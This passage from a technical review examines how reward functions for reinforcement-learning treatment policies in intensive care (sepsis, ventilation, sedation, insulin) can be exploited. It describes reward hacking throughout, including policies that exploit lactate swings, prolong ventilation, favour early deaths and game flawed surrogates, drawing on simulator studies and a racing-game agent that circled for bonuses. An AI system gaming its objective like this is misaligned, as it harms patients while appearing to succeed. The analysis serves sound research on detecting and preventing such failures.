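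The formula gives patients who deteriorate and slowly recover a higher lactate reward than patients who stay stable, and it also credits the doses given along the way. This is a more realistic problem than a policy learning to repeatedly raise and lower lactate, which is unlikely because fluids and vasopressors do not control lactate that precisely. Agents do learn such cycles in games. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course.

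A researcher can check for this without training a policy. Among patients whose lactate ended close to where it began, the lactate rewards should add up to about zero. If the average is clearly positive, the formula rewards fluctuation. The remedy is to apply the cap to the level of lactate instead of the change:

$$r_t = f(\text{lactate}_t) - f(\text{lactate}_{t+1})$$

Here *f* can be any function that levels off at high values. Whenever the surrogate goes back to its starting value, the rewards along the way then sum to zero, apart from the effect of discounting.

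### Lingering

When a policy is rewarded for each step a patient spends in a good state, the total reward grows with the number of steps. Yousuf and colleagues give ventilated patients an hourly score from 0 to 1, based on the share of seven measurements within a safe range. Blood pH, oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements count twice as much as blood pressure and heart rate. A patient with perfect measurements would earn 48 points in two days on the ventilator and 240 points in ten.

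The policy does not decide when the ventilator comes off, but its settings affect when the patient is ready. Generous support can keep the oxygen level in range while the patient's own breathing muscles weaken. Discounting reduces the incentive to prolong ventilation but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99 per hour, two days of perfect measurements have a discounted value of about 38 points at the start of ventilation, compared with about 91 for ten days.

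Yousuf and colleagues added a penalty for each step to prevent this, and *medR* makes its health score shrink over time for the same reason. Neither paper reports a policy that actually kept patients in intensive care to collect rewards. A researcher can look for the problem by checking whether, among survivors who were equally ill at the start, those who stayed longer have higher returns.

### Ending the episode early

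A penalty for each step can create the opposite incentive, as with the NEWS2 reward. Yousuf and colleagues subtract 1 per step, so a step where the patient's measurements score 0.6 has a reward of −0.4. If every step scores 0.6, then counting only these two terms and without discounting, a patient who dies at step 10 has a higher return (−4) than one who survives and leaves the ventilator at step 50 (−20).

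A third term in their reward counteracts this. At each step, it adds a weight *w* times the patient's ventilator-free days divided by a limit, usually 28 or 30 days. A patient who dies on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days. With a 28-day limit, the patient who came off the ventilator after 50 hours has about 26, which adds 0.93*w* per step. The survivor's return is then higher than that of the patient who died early if *w* is above about 0.35.

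The longer a survivor spends on the ventilator, the larger *w* must be for survival to score better than the early death. For a survivor with the same measurements who spends 14 days on the ventilator, *w* must be above 0.78. A patient who needs the full 28 days has no ventilator-free days, so the return is about −270 whatever the weight, and the reward ranks dying on the first day above surviving.

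These figures follow from the formula and an assumed score of 0.6. Yousuf and colleagues do not report that their policies shortened lives, but one of their checks could not have detected it. They treat a negative correlation between estimated value and episode length as a good sign, because patients who recover come off the ventilator sooner. However, patients who die early also have short episodes. Researchers should calculate this correlation separately for survivors and patients who died, and compare the average return of early deaths with that of slow recoveries.

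### Harm after the reward window

Sepsis data usually end 48 hours after onset. A large volume of fluid may raise blood pressure within that window and cause breathing trouble after it. Unless the reward reflects later events, the algorithm credits the fluid with the early improvement without counting the later harm.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this an error of scope, in which the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. Its example is a city that monitors traffic only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

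Discounting can shorten the window even when the data cover a longer period. With 4-hour steps and γ = 0.7, a harm that appears one day after the dose gets 12% of the weight of an immediate one, and a harm that appears two days after it gets just over 1%. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 94% and 89%.

The 6S trial of starch suggests that harm from a treatment can appear late, but we can only infer whether a learned policy would exploit the delay. It would be a warning sign if patients treated as the policy recommends looked better at the end of the window than similar patients treated differently, but were no more likely to be alive at 90 days. Checking this requires a database that records deaths after discharge.

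### Rare treatments that happened to precede survival

Some treatments appear only a few times in the records, and all the patients who received them survived by chance. The algorithm can then overestimate how much those treatments improve survival.

*Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes a case of this in GYMIC, a simulator of sepsis patients. Its developers trained a neural network on MIMIC records to predict a patient's next state from the history of states and doses. An algorithm can then train on simulated patients, with a reward at discharge or death and smaller rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate. Liventsev and colleagues report that the simulator overfitted badly, so treatments that had occurred a few times and always ended well became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery in the simulator, although they are risky in reality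 and may be very harmful.

Such perfect records are common in small samples. Suppose that 70% of patients survive whatever dose they receive. Five patients on the same rare dose will then all survive 17% of the time. If a state has eight rare doses with five patients each, the chance that at least one dose has a perfect record is 77%. An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest observed survival rate will then choose one of these doses. With 20 patients on a dose, the chance of a perfect record falls below 0.1%.

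The AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences for each transition therefore gave limited protection against chance results. Readers can check for this by counting the patients in similar states who received each recommended dose. If the policy's advantage disappears without the recommendations based on fewer than, say, 20 patients, the advantage probably came from luck.

GYMIC's developers also proposed a penalty for high doses. The penalty lowers the reward for dangerous silver bullets, but Liventsev and colleagues point out that it builds in the developers' belief about good treatment. So if a policy recommends low doses in this simulator, that is weak evidence that low doses are better.

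### Confounding by severity

Clinicians treat sicker patients more aggressively, which may explain the bias against aggressive treatment that Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found in their sepsis policies. In this invented example, a drug reduces mortality in both mild and severe cases, but the records do not distinguish between them:

| | Patients | Given the drug | Mortality without the drug | Mortality with the drug |
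|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Severe | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Among the 100 patients who received the drug, mortality is 34%, because most of them were severely ill. Among the 100 who did not, it is 18%. An algorithm given only these totals will withhold the drug from everyone. Mortality would then rise from 26% under the clinicians to 30%, while giving everyone the drug would lower it to 24%.

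Rewards based on changes in a surrogate can produce the opposite error. Clinicians tend to raise the dose when a patient's lactate is highest, and an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one even if the treatment does nothing. The high dose then gets credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

Confounding is a likely explanation when a policy recommends less treatment for the sickest patients. Another sign of confounding is a substantial change in the estimated effect of a dose when researchers add more measures of severity to the state. Adding mortality to the reward does not help, because mortality is the misleading signal in the example above.

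### Glucose control in simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can measure both the surrogate and the true outcome for the same policy. Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues did this for type 1 diabetes, using an extension of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The algorithm chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient whose meals raise glucose. Both groups used similar quantities, health risk and cost, but they swapped which was the surrogate and which was the true outcome. This difference is easy to miss when later papers cite the two studies together.

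Pan and colleagues based their surrogate reward on a standard measure of glucose risk. The true outcome was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit for low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger neural networks lowered the risk of low glucose more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin and raised the total cost. At those prices, the larger networks must have used more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each emergency visit they prevented.

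This meets the formal definition of reward hacking, but it is a poor example of harm to health. The patient paid more but was at lower risk, so someone who cares mainly about health would say that the surrogate worked.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a surrogate that prioritized the cost of insulin, while the true outcome was the patient's health risk. The base policy imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The table gives the median health reward over five training runs, in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

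| Policy | Health reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the surrogate alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the surrogate, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the base policy | −73.4 to −74.8 |
| Trained on the surrogate, with a penalty for reaching different combinations of glucose level and dose | −47.6 to −48.9 |
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 |

Training on the surrogate alone made the health score more than eight times as bad as under the base policy, although the surrogate had correlated with health under that policy. Of these studies, this one shows reward hacking in a medical task most clearly. However, the surrogate was extreme, since no clinician would judge diabetes care mainly by the price of insulin. The experiment shows that a positive correlation is not enough to prevent reward hacking, but it does not show how often lactate or SOFA would fail in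 the same way.

Penalising unusual doses prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose achieved up to 86% of the improvement from training on health itself. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer would not know without measuring the true outcome.

Pan and colleagues also tested rewards for traffic control, the response to COVID-19 and a video game. Of the nine flawed rewards they tested, five led to worse true outcomes, often even though the surrogate and the true reward were strongly correlated. In several cases a larger network did more damage because it was better at exploiting the flaw. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the surrogate stayed about the same. If the same applies to drugs, a policy that recommends exact doses has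 more room to exploit a bad reward than one limited to 25 dose bins, but a traffic simulation is not enough to establish this.

### What changes when the algorithm learns from records

In both glucose experiments, the algorithm could try new doses and see what happened to the simulated patient. An offline algorithm cannot discover an exploit that way, and conservative methods such as BCQ and CQL discourage it from choosing doses with little supporting data. This should prevent the most extreme forms of reward hacking, which usually involve situations that the base policy rarely produces.

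Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes this more precise. Let $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ be the learned policy's gains over the base policy in the surrogate and the true reward, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and *r* their correlation. For a policy that does nothing the base policy never does,

$$\frac{\Delta_T}{\sigma_T} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

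The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute patients over combinations of state and dose. It is zero if the policies behave identically. The true outcome is certain to improve only if the gain in the surrogate exceeds the square-root term.

Suppose that, for a single decision, the correlation is 0.5 and the learned policy always chooses a dose that clinicians chose half the time. Then χ² is 1, and the surrogate has to improve by at least 0.87 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any benefit. If clinicians chose the dose only 5% of the time, χ² is 19 and the required improvement is 3.8 standard deviations. A smaller improvement may still help patients, but the bound does not rule out harm.

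The bound is hard to apply to hospital records. It depends on the correlation between the surrogate and the true reward at each step, but survival is known only once per patient. Researchers would also have to estimate how much the new policy improves the surrogate without trying the policy on anyone.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing only differences in doses does not generally guarantee an improvement, because small differences add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a sepsis policy could choose a common dose at every step but produce a sequence that no patient in the records received.

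*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that conservative methods can perform well even when trained on the wrong reward. The researchers replaced every reward in data from a simulated hopping robot with zero, a random number or the negative of the correct reward. The resulting policies often did better than the controllers that had produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the correct reward. Several algorithms, including CQL and IQL, showed the same effect on dozens of datasets.

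Li and colleagues attribute this result to both the algorithm and the data. A conservative algorithm avoids actions that could lead outside the data at any later point, which they call a survival instinct. The data also happened to favour safe hopping, because recordings ended when the robot fell, and staying within the data for a long time therefore meant staying upright. As a result, the algorithm learned to hop safely whatever the reward.

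Intensive care records are less favourable, although absurd treatments are rare in them because trained clinicians chose the doses. An episode can end because the patient recovered or died, and a long episode often means severe illness. The records also contain thousands of deaths, so a policy can stay entirely within the recorded data and still lead to death. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased towards the wrong behaviour, even a correct reward will not produce the right policy.

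They also argue that a wrong reward can affect an offline algorithm more when the data are broader. Records of varied clinical practice let the algorithm compare treatments, but they also cover more policies, including harmful ones that score well on the surrogate. Pooling records from many hospitals would therefore make it more important to get the reward right.

Li and colleagues suggest training the same algorithm on the same data with wrong rewards, a control experiment that sepsis researchers could easily adopt. If a policy trained on random rewards appears to save as many lives as one trained on lactate and SOFA, the apparent benefit can't be attributed to the surrogate. The policies have to be compared on estimated mortality, because a comparison on the lactate reward would favour the policy trained on it.

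Policies with higher estimated rewards often depart further from the recorded treatments. Yousuf and colleagues compared three ventilator policies by estimated return and by how typical their settings were of the recorded ones. All three had higher estimated returns than the clinicians, and the higher a policy's return, the less typical its settings were. The researchers considered the policy closest to practice the most likely to be adopted, but cautioned that an offline algorithm can still propose an unsafe setting if the records contain it.

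A policy may be harmful without using unusual doses. The extra fluid that the lactate group received in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK comes to about 200 mL per 4-hour step, well within ordinary practice. If a lactate reward led a policy to give the same extra fluid, a constraint that excludes only rare doses would not prevent it, even if the fluid did harm.

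## Combining surrogates with mortality in one reward

Adding mortality to the reward is the obvious protection against a policy that improves lactate while harming the patient. The protection depends on the reward's weights, because a large enough improvement in the surrogate can offset some additional deaths in the total reward.

### How many deaths a fall in lactate can offset

Raghu and colleagues used terminal rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, a difference of 30 points. Each percentage-point increase in mortality therefore lowers the expected terminal reward by 0.30 points. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate adds 1.52 points, so, ignoring discounting, it offsets an increase in mortality of about 5 percentage points.

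Suppose that 100 patients could receive either of two doses. Dose B lowers lactate by 1 mmol/L more than dose A, but four more patients die. Dose B gains 152 points for lactate and loses 120 for the deaths, so a policy that maximises this reward chooses it. Each extra death subtracts 30 points, so the policy would choose dose A only if dose B led to more than five extra deaths among the 100 patients.

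Wang and colleagues use 25 points for survival and −25 for death, along with a heavier weight on SOFA. This changes both rates:

| Reward | Points between survival and death | Worth of a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate | Worth of a 1-point fall in SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 30 | 5.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 3.0 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |

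Under Wang and colleagues' reward, a lower SOFA score also earns 0.1 points at every later step, worth another 0.2 percentage points each time.

These rates describe how the reward trades deaths against lactate or SOFA scores, but they are easy to misread as estimates of how many deaths a better score prevents. If lowering lactate saves lives, the terminal reward already counts those lives, and the lactate term rewards the same improvement again. A designer therefore needs a separate reason to include the surrogate. It might measure something that matters to survivors, such as time spent with failing organs, in which case the exchange rate is a value judgement that clinicians and patients can discuss. If the surrogate is there only to help the algorithm learn, the reward should not trade any lives for lower lactate.

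Raghu and colleagues cap the lactate reward at each step, which keeps it small next to the terminal reward, but these rewards add up over several steps. A patient whose lactate falls from 6 to 2 mmol/L in four equal steps earns 6.1 points, equal to the expected gain in terminal reward from lowering the risk of death by 20 percentage points.

Other terms in the reward also imply a trade-off against mortality. Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same 30-point difference between survival and death, and subtract 10 points for breaking sepsis guidelines. Before they scale and cap the total, avoiding a breach counts as much as lowering the risk of death by 33 percentage points. Few clinicians would accept that much added risk to follow a guideline, although the guidelines exist to save lives and the designers may have meant the penalty as a rough safeguard.

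### Pain against survival

Romero-Hernández and Camara wrote a composite for sedatives and painkillers in which the exchange rate is easier to see, because both parts run from 0 to 1:

$$r_t = -w_p\,\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\text{pain}_t}{\text{pain}_{\max}} \;-\; w_m\,[\text{last step}]\,[\text{patient died}]$$

Here *T* is the number of hours in the stay, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *T* turns the sum of the pain terms into average pain, so a long stay gets the same pain penalty as a short one with the same average. The mortality weight *w_m* is ten times the pain weight *w_p*. Without discounting, cutting average pain by a fifth of the scale, such as from 6 to 4 out of 10, can therefore offset a rise in mortality of 2 percentage points.

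Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the patient. Someone near the end of life might accept it, but a young patient with a treatable infection probably would not. Romero-Hernández and Camara report that they chose their settings, including the weights, by how well the neural networks fitted the validation data. Raghu and colleagues found that terminal rewards of ±15 helped keep their network stable. These are reasonable engineering criteria, but they can't be used to determine how many deaths are acceptable in return for less pain or lower lactate.

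### Discounting changes the rate

Because a surrogate reward arrives soon after the dose and the terminal reward may arrive much later, discounting gives mortality less weight relative to the surrogate in early decisions than in late ones. At the first of 18 sepsis decisions with γ = 0.99, the 30-point difference in reward between survival and death shrinks to about 25. An immediate 1 mmol/L fall in lactate then offsets a 6-percentage-point increase in the probability of death, compared with 5 points without discounting.

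With γ = 0.7, a value that researchers have used for sepsis, the 30 points shrink to 0.07. An immediate lactate fall of 0.035 mmol/L, far too small for a laboratory to measure reliably, would then outweigh the difference between certain survival and certain death. The mortality term would therefore have almost no influence on the first day of treatment.

Short time steps have the same effect if the designer keeps γ unchanged. Romero-Hernández and Camara use γ = 0.99 with one-hour steps. The table shows how large an increase in mortality can be offset in the reward by reducing pain by a fifth of the scale for the whole stay.

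| Length of stay | Without discounting | Seen from the first hour, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 percentage points | 2.9 percentage points |
| 10 days | 2 percentage points | 8.4 percentage points |
| 20 days | 2 percentage points | 51 percentage points |

They wanted the penalty for a death to exceed any possible gain from relieving pain. The undiscounted formula does this, but with discounting, in the first hour of a stay longer than about 15 days, eliminating the worst possible pain is worth more than preventing a certain death. Their algorithm penalises departures from clinicians' doses, which limits how far a policy can put pain relief ahead of survival.

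A designer who shortens the steps can keep the rate stable by adjusting γ. A factor of 0.99 per 4 hours corresponds to 0.9975 per hour. It also helps to calculate and report the exchange rate for both an early and a late decision.

### When the terminal reward drowns the rest

Raising the reward for survival and the penalty for death makes a policy less likely to accept a higher risk of death in exchange for better surrogate values, but it can leave the surrogate with almost no influence. Yousuf and colleagues tested this with ventilator settings. They combined a range reward, which gives up to 1 point per hour for keeping measurements within safe limits, with a terminal reward of 100 for survival or −100 for death. They then tested whether episodes with better measurements received higher Q-values. The correlation was 0.04, compared with −0.04 when they trained on mortality alone, so adding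 the range reward made almost no difference.

This result comes from the variation in survival, not from the exchange rate, which gives the surrogate a sensible value. Suppose a policy keeps an extra tenth of the weighted measurements in range for two days. It earns 4.8 points, as much as it would for lowering mortality by 2.4 percentage points. But if 30% of patients die, the terminal reward varies between patients with a standard deviation of about 92 points. A trial would need about 5,700 patients per group to detect a difference of 4.8 points in total return against that much variation.

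A smaller terminal reward produces less noise but reduces the penalty for a death by the same proportion. Clipping Q-values also constrains the reward design. Raghu and colleagues clipped them to between −20 and 20 to stabilise learning, which leaves room for only 5 points of surrogate reward on top of the 15 for certain survival.

One sensible response is to train policies with several weights and see how much the recommended doses change. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for mechanical ventilation, multiplying their intermediate reward by six weights from 0.25 to 8. The choice of weight matters little if the recommendations barely change over such a range, but it needs a clinical justification if they change a lot.

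### Surrogates that leave the best policy unchanged

It is possible to add surrogate rewards with an exchange rate of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ, the potential, that scores each state by how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

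$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An early experiment with a simulated bicycle shows why the subtraction matters. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts that the researchers rewarded the rider for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, moving away subtracts the reward that moving closer added, so a full circle earns no net reward.

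For a sepsis policy, Φ could be minus the SOFA score. The table shows two patients who both start with a score of 8. It leaves out discounting and sets the potential to zero when the episode ends.

| SOFA scores | First step | Second step | Final step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 → 7 → end | +2 | −1 | +7 | 8 |
| 8 → 10 → 12 → end | −2 | −2 | +12 | 8 |

Of the sicker patient's final reward of 12, 4 points only make up for what this patient lost in the first two steps. The remaining 8 equal the starting score, which is also the other patient's total, so the large final reward gives the sicker patient no overall advantage.

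Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general sum. Each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign as the state the patient enters and once with a minus sign as the state the patient leaves. With discounting, the two still cancel exactly, because the γ in the formula makes up for the one-step delay. For an episode of *N* steps, this leaves:

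$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, shaping only subtracts Φ(*s*₀) from the return. The patient's starting state is fixed before anyone chooses a dose, so every policy, optimal or not, loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument works from any later state. As Klassen notes, every Q-value becomes Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*), which lowers the values of all doses in a state equally.

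The ideal potential would be the value of the state under the best policy. That value is unknown, but a model of mortality risk can approximate it. If the terminal reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has an expected terminal reward of 6 points, and one with a risk of 20% has 9. A step that lowers the predicted risk from 30% to 20% would therefore earn 3 points immediately. Even if the risk model is wrong, the best policy is still the one that minimises deaths.

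Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse for some decision process. Such a change may still work in a particular case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so it does not correct that reward's faults. If the terminal reward counts only deaths in intensive care, shaping with lactate will not make the policy account for deaths on the ward. Shaping also cannot add a preference for survival with two days of organ failure over survival with ten. A designer who wants that preference has to put it in the original reward, which means deciding how much a day of organ failure counts relative to a death.

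Mistakes are easiest to make at the end of the episode. In an example from Grześ, the better of two possible endings has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Unless the designer resets both potentials to zero, the algorithm chooses the worse ending for any γ above about 0.1.

This error is easy to make with sepsis data because most studies stop 48 hours after onset, when many patients are still ill. If Φ is minus the SOFA score and the designer keeps its value at the last step, a patient who finishes with a score of 2 receives 8 points more than one who finishes with 10. When survival and death differ by 50 points, those 8 points are equivalent to a difference of 16 percentage points in mortality. Leaving out the extra reward in the last step does not fix the problem, as Grześ points out, because the potential of the state before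 it then does not cancel. The potential must be zero wherever a recorded episode stops, even if the same state has its usual potential in the middle of another patient's episode.

The potential must also depend only on what was known when the clinician chose the dose. If a researcher fills gaps in lactate by linear interpolation between tests, the value before the dose depends partly on a result measured after it. Subtracting that value then affects doses differently, and the guarantee no longer applies.

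Shaping with one potential per state would not have reduced the number of patients the AI Clinician needed. Its developers estimated a decision process from the records and solved it exactly, and the theorem would have applied to that estimated process as well. They would have obtained the same policy as with mortality alone, including every dose that looked good because a few patients happened to survive.

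Neural networks do not solve the process exactly, so shaping can affect what they learn. It provides information about a dose earlier, which helps when training would otherwise stop before the outcome had influenced the early decisions. Ng, Harada and Russell report large savings in learning time. However, the main experiments that Klassen reproduces use grid worlds, where the algorithm can try actions without limit, whereas faster learning adds no data to a hospital dataset. If training stops early, the policy also still partly reflects the surrogate, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged is weakest when shaping helps most.

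Shaping is nonetheless the better default when a designer wants surrogates only to aid learning. With enough data and training, an algorithm that uses shaping will stop accepting higher mortality in exchange for better lactate levels, whereas one that uses an ordinary composite reward will still make that trade even with unlimited data.

### Why the usual sepsis reward lacks this form

The 2017 formula resembles potential-based shaping because it rewards changes in SOFA and lactate, but it differs in several ways. The most important is that it caps the change in lactate rather than the level, so the rewards for rises and falls need not cancel. This causes the problem in the cycling example. The penalty of 0.025 for an unchanged SOFA score does not cancel either, because no later reward offsets it.

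The SOFA term comes closest to potential-based shaping. With a potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score, it lacks only the discount factor and the adjustment at the end of the episode. For a patient with a SOFA score of 10, omitting the discount factor changes the reward by about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.99, which hardly matters. At γ = 0.7, the change is 0.375 per step, three times the reward for a one-point change in SOFA. Wang and colleagues' reward departs further from potential-based shaping because it also subtracts a tenth of the SOFA score at every step.

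Converting the formula is simple:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \Phi(s) = -0.125\,\text{SOFA} - f(\text{lactate})$$

Here *f* rises with lactate and levels off at high values, and Φ is zero at the end of the episode. The terminal reward for survival or death is unchanged. Whether a SOFA point is weighted at 0.125 or 1 then affects how the algorithm learns but no longer changes which policy is best, so the designer does not have to defend the weight as a value judgement.

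### Ventilator-free days

Trials of mechanical ventilation often combine survival and recovery in a single outcome. Ventilator-free days count how many of the first 28 days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Under the conventional definition, a survivor ventilated for 5 days scores 23, and anyone who dies within the 28 days scores 0.

Ventilator-free days also set an exchange rate between mortality and time on the ventilator. The conventional definition counts them over 28 days and gives 0 to patients who die. Suppose 30% of patients die and the survivors each spend 10 days on the ventilator. The average is 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 ventilator-free days. If a different strategy shortened ventilation to 7 days but raised mortality to 40%, the average would still be 0.6 × 21 = 12.6. Three fewer ventilator days for each survivor would exactly offset ten more deaths per hundred patients. A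 survivor who needs the ventilator for all 28 days also scores 0.

Yousuf and colleagues changed the rule for patients who die after coming off the ventilator. They count the days between coming off and death, to distinguish these patients from those who die while ventilated. As a result, a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 15 scores 10, higher than a survivor ventilated for 20 days, who scores 8. The conventional score of 0 for the death would prevent this. Their rule for patients who return to the ventilator is more defensible. It counts only the days until they go back, so taking someone off too early gets little reward.

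They also had to decide when to give the reward for ventilator-free days. When they gave it only at the end, a high weight made the safe-range reward irrelevant. With a low weight, the algorithm did not credit early decisions unless γ was high, and a high γ makes value estimates noisier. They instead gave part of the reward at every hourly step, in proportion to the final number of ventilator-free days.

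Paying at each step multiplies the reward by the length of the episode. Yousuf and colleagues argue that this does not encourage longer ventilation, because the ventilator-free days fall to zero as ventilation approaches 28 days. But the product of the two numbers rises before it falls. For a survivor ventilated for *d* days, the sum of these hourly payments is

$$24\,d \times w \times \frac{28-d}{28}$$

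where *w* is the weight. With *w* = 1, this comes to about 45 points for 2 days on the ventilator and 168 points for 14 days, where it peaks.

Their penalty of 1 point per hour favors shorter ventilation, but whether it is large enough to give shorter ventilation the higher return depends on *w*. In the earlier example, with measurements that score 0.6 at every step, *w* had to be about 0.78 for survival after 14 days of ventilation to rank above an early death. At that weight, a survivor ventilated for 7 days has a higher return (31) than one ventilated for 2 days (16). Discounting at 0.99 per hour narrows the gap to 15 against 12.

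In their data, the new reward's Q-values correlated negatively with episode length (−0.33), so longer ventilation did not receive higher Q-values overall at the weight they used. The rewards based on mortality gave correlations between −0.31 and −0.33, so the new reward's Q-values reflected the duration of ventilation no better. Their correlation with safe measurements was much higher than under the mortality rewards, at 0.37, but this shows only that the Q-values follow a quantity the reward already contains.

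Giving the conventional score once, at the end of the episode, avoids both the ranking error and the hourly multiplication. But it again makes early decisions hard to credit, and potential-based shaping is a safer way to ease that problem than rewarding the outcome repeatedly.

### Penalties that depend on when the patient dies

Roggeveen and colleagues graded outcomes more finely. Their appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, lists separate penalties for deaths in intensive care and for what appear to be later deaths on the ward.

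| Time of death | In intensive care | In hospital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | −300 | −300 |
| 3 to 7 days | −200 | −150 |
| 7 to 14 days | −100 | −50 |
| 14 to 28 days | −100 | −10 |
| After 28 days | −200 | none listed |

Survivors earn between 50 and 150 points for leaving intensive care within 28 days, and more the sooner they leave. They earn another 150 points for going home, 50 if they came from home and move to a nursing home or similar facility, and 10 if they came from such a facility and return to one. The appendix presents the total as a stand-in for more exact measures such as quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by its quality.

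Penalising early deaths more heavily has a plausible justification, since recent treatment is more likely to have caused a death on day 2 than one on day 20. But it also rewards postponing unavoidable deaths. Delaying such a death in intensive care from day 2 to day 10 raises the return by 200 points, which is more than the 160 points for saving a nursing home resident who would have died on day 10 but instead leaves intensive care on day 12 and returns to the nursing home.

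The reward also behaves oddly at the boundaries between periods. The penalty for a death in intensive care is 100 points on day 27 and 200 on day 29, so after three weeks of postponing death, the policy would earn more reward by not postponing it further. On day 20, the penalty is 90 points smaller for a death on the ward than for one in intensive care. A ventilator policy's settings can affect when patients are ready to move to the ward, although the policy does not decide when they move.

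A smoother alternative would keep the same penalty for every death within 90 days and use timing only to assign that penalty to doses. Recent doses would still count more, but a later death would not score better than an earlier one.

The intermediate reward in the same appendix includes 3 points for each step with good oxygenation. At the highest of the six weights this becomes 24 points, so 25 such steps equal the 600-point difference between the best survival and the worst death. At the lowest weight it would take 800 steps. As printed, the formula also penalises a large rise in the oxygenation ratio, which is normally an improvement. The signs make sense if the change means the earlier value minus the later one, which anyone reusing the reward would need to check.

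### Ranking outcomes instead of weighting them

Trialists who do not want to assign death a numerical weight sometimes rank outcomes instead. The best-known method, the win ratio, compares every patient on one treatment with every patient on the other, first on survival. If one patient survived and the other died, the survivor's treatment wins. If both survived, the comparison moves to the next outcome, such as days on the ventilator. The win ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses.

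A ranking that puts death first can still favour the treatment with more deaths. In the ventilator example, strategy A has 30% mortality and 10 days of ventilation, and strategy B has 40% mortality and 7 days. Only the patient on B survives in 18% of pairs, and only the patient on A survives in 28%. Both survive in 42% of pairs, and B wins all of these because its survivors come off the ventilator sooner. B therefore wins 60% of pairs and loses 28%, for a win ratio of 2.1. The result would be the same if B shortened ventilation by an hour instead of three days, because the ranking ignores the size of a difference.

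Wins are hard to use in reinforcement learning because the Bellman update needs rewards that belong to one patient and add up over time, and a win is defined only between two patients. A designer could instead give each patient a terminal reward equal to the share of recorded patients who did worse, counting ties as half. If 30% of the recorded patients died, every death would score 0.15, the longest-ventilated survivor 0.30, and the quickest recovery close to 1. Moving a survivor from the slowest recovery to the quickest would then count more than four times as much as saving a patient who recovers slowest. The ranking therefore still sets an exchange rate between survival and speed of recovery, and that rate depends on which patients are in the database.

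Another approach estimates mortality and the surrogate separately. The algorithm first discards any dose whose estimated mortality is more than, say, 2 percentage points above the lowest, and then uses the surrogate to choose among the rest. A margin like this is easier to explain to clinicians than a weight of −2 on lactate. However, the policy can still accept up to 2 points of extra estimated mortality at each of 18 decisions, and these increases could add up.

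Ranking also requires mortality estimates that are accurate to within the margin. With about 19 patients per dose in each state, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a 2-point margin would discard doses mostly by chance. A margin wide enough to allow for this error would keep nearly every dose, and the surrogate would then determine the choice. Ranking is more useful for comparing two finished policies in a trial, where enough patients can receive each policy to measure mortality directly.

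## Learning the reward from clinicians, and setting limits outside it

The designer of a composite reward must decide how much a fall in lactate counts relative to a death, and few can justify the number they choose. Clinicians make similar trade-offs when they treat patients, so some researchers infer the reward from what clinicians did or wrote. Others leave some trade-offs out of the reward and instead limit the doses the policy can choose.

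### Inferring a reward from recorded doses

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain recorded decisions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the best policy. For example, if clinicians keep raising the vasopressor dose until mean arterial pressure reaches 65 mmHg and then stop, a reward for reaching 65 explains their choices better than a reward for reaching 90.

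In a common version, the designer lists the measurements that might matter and the algorithm finds their weights *w*. It assumes that clinicians choose better doses more often:

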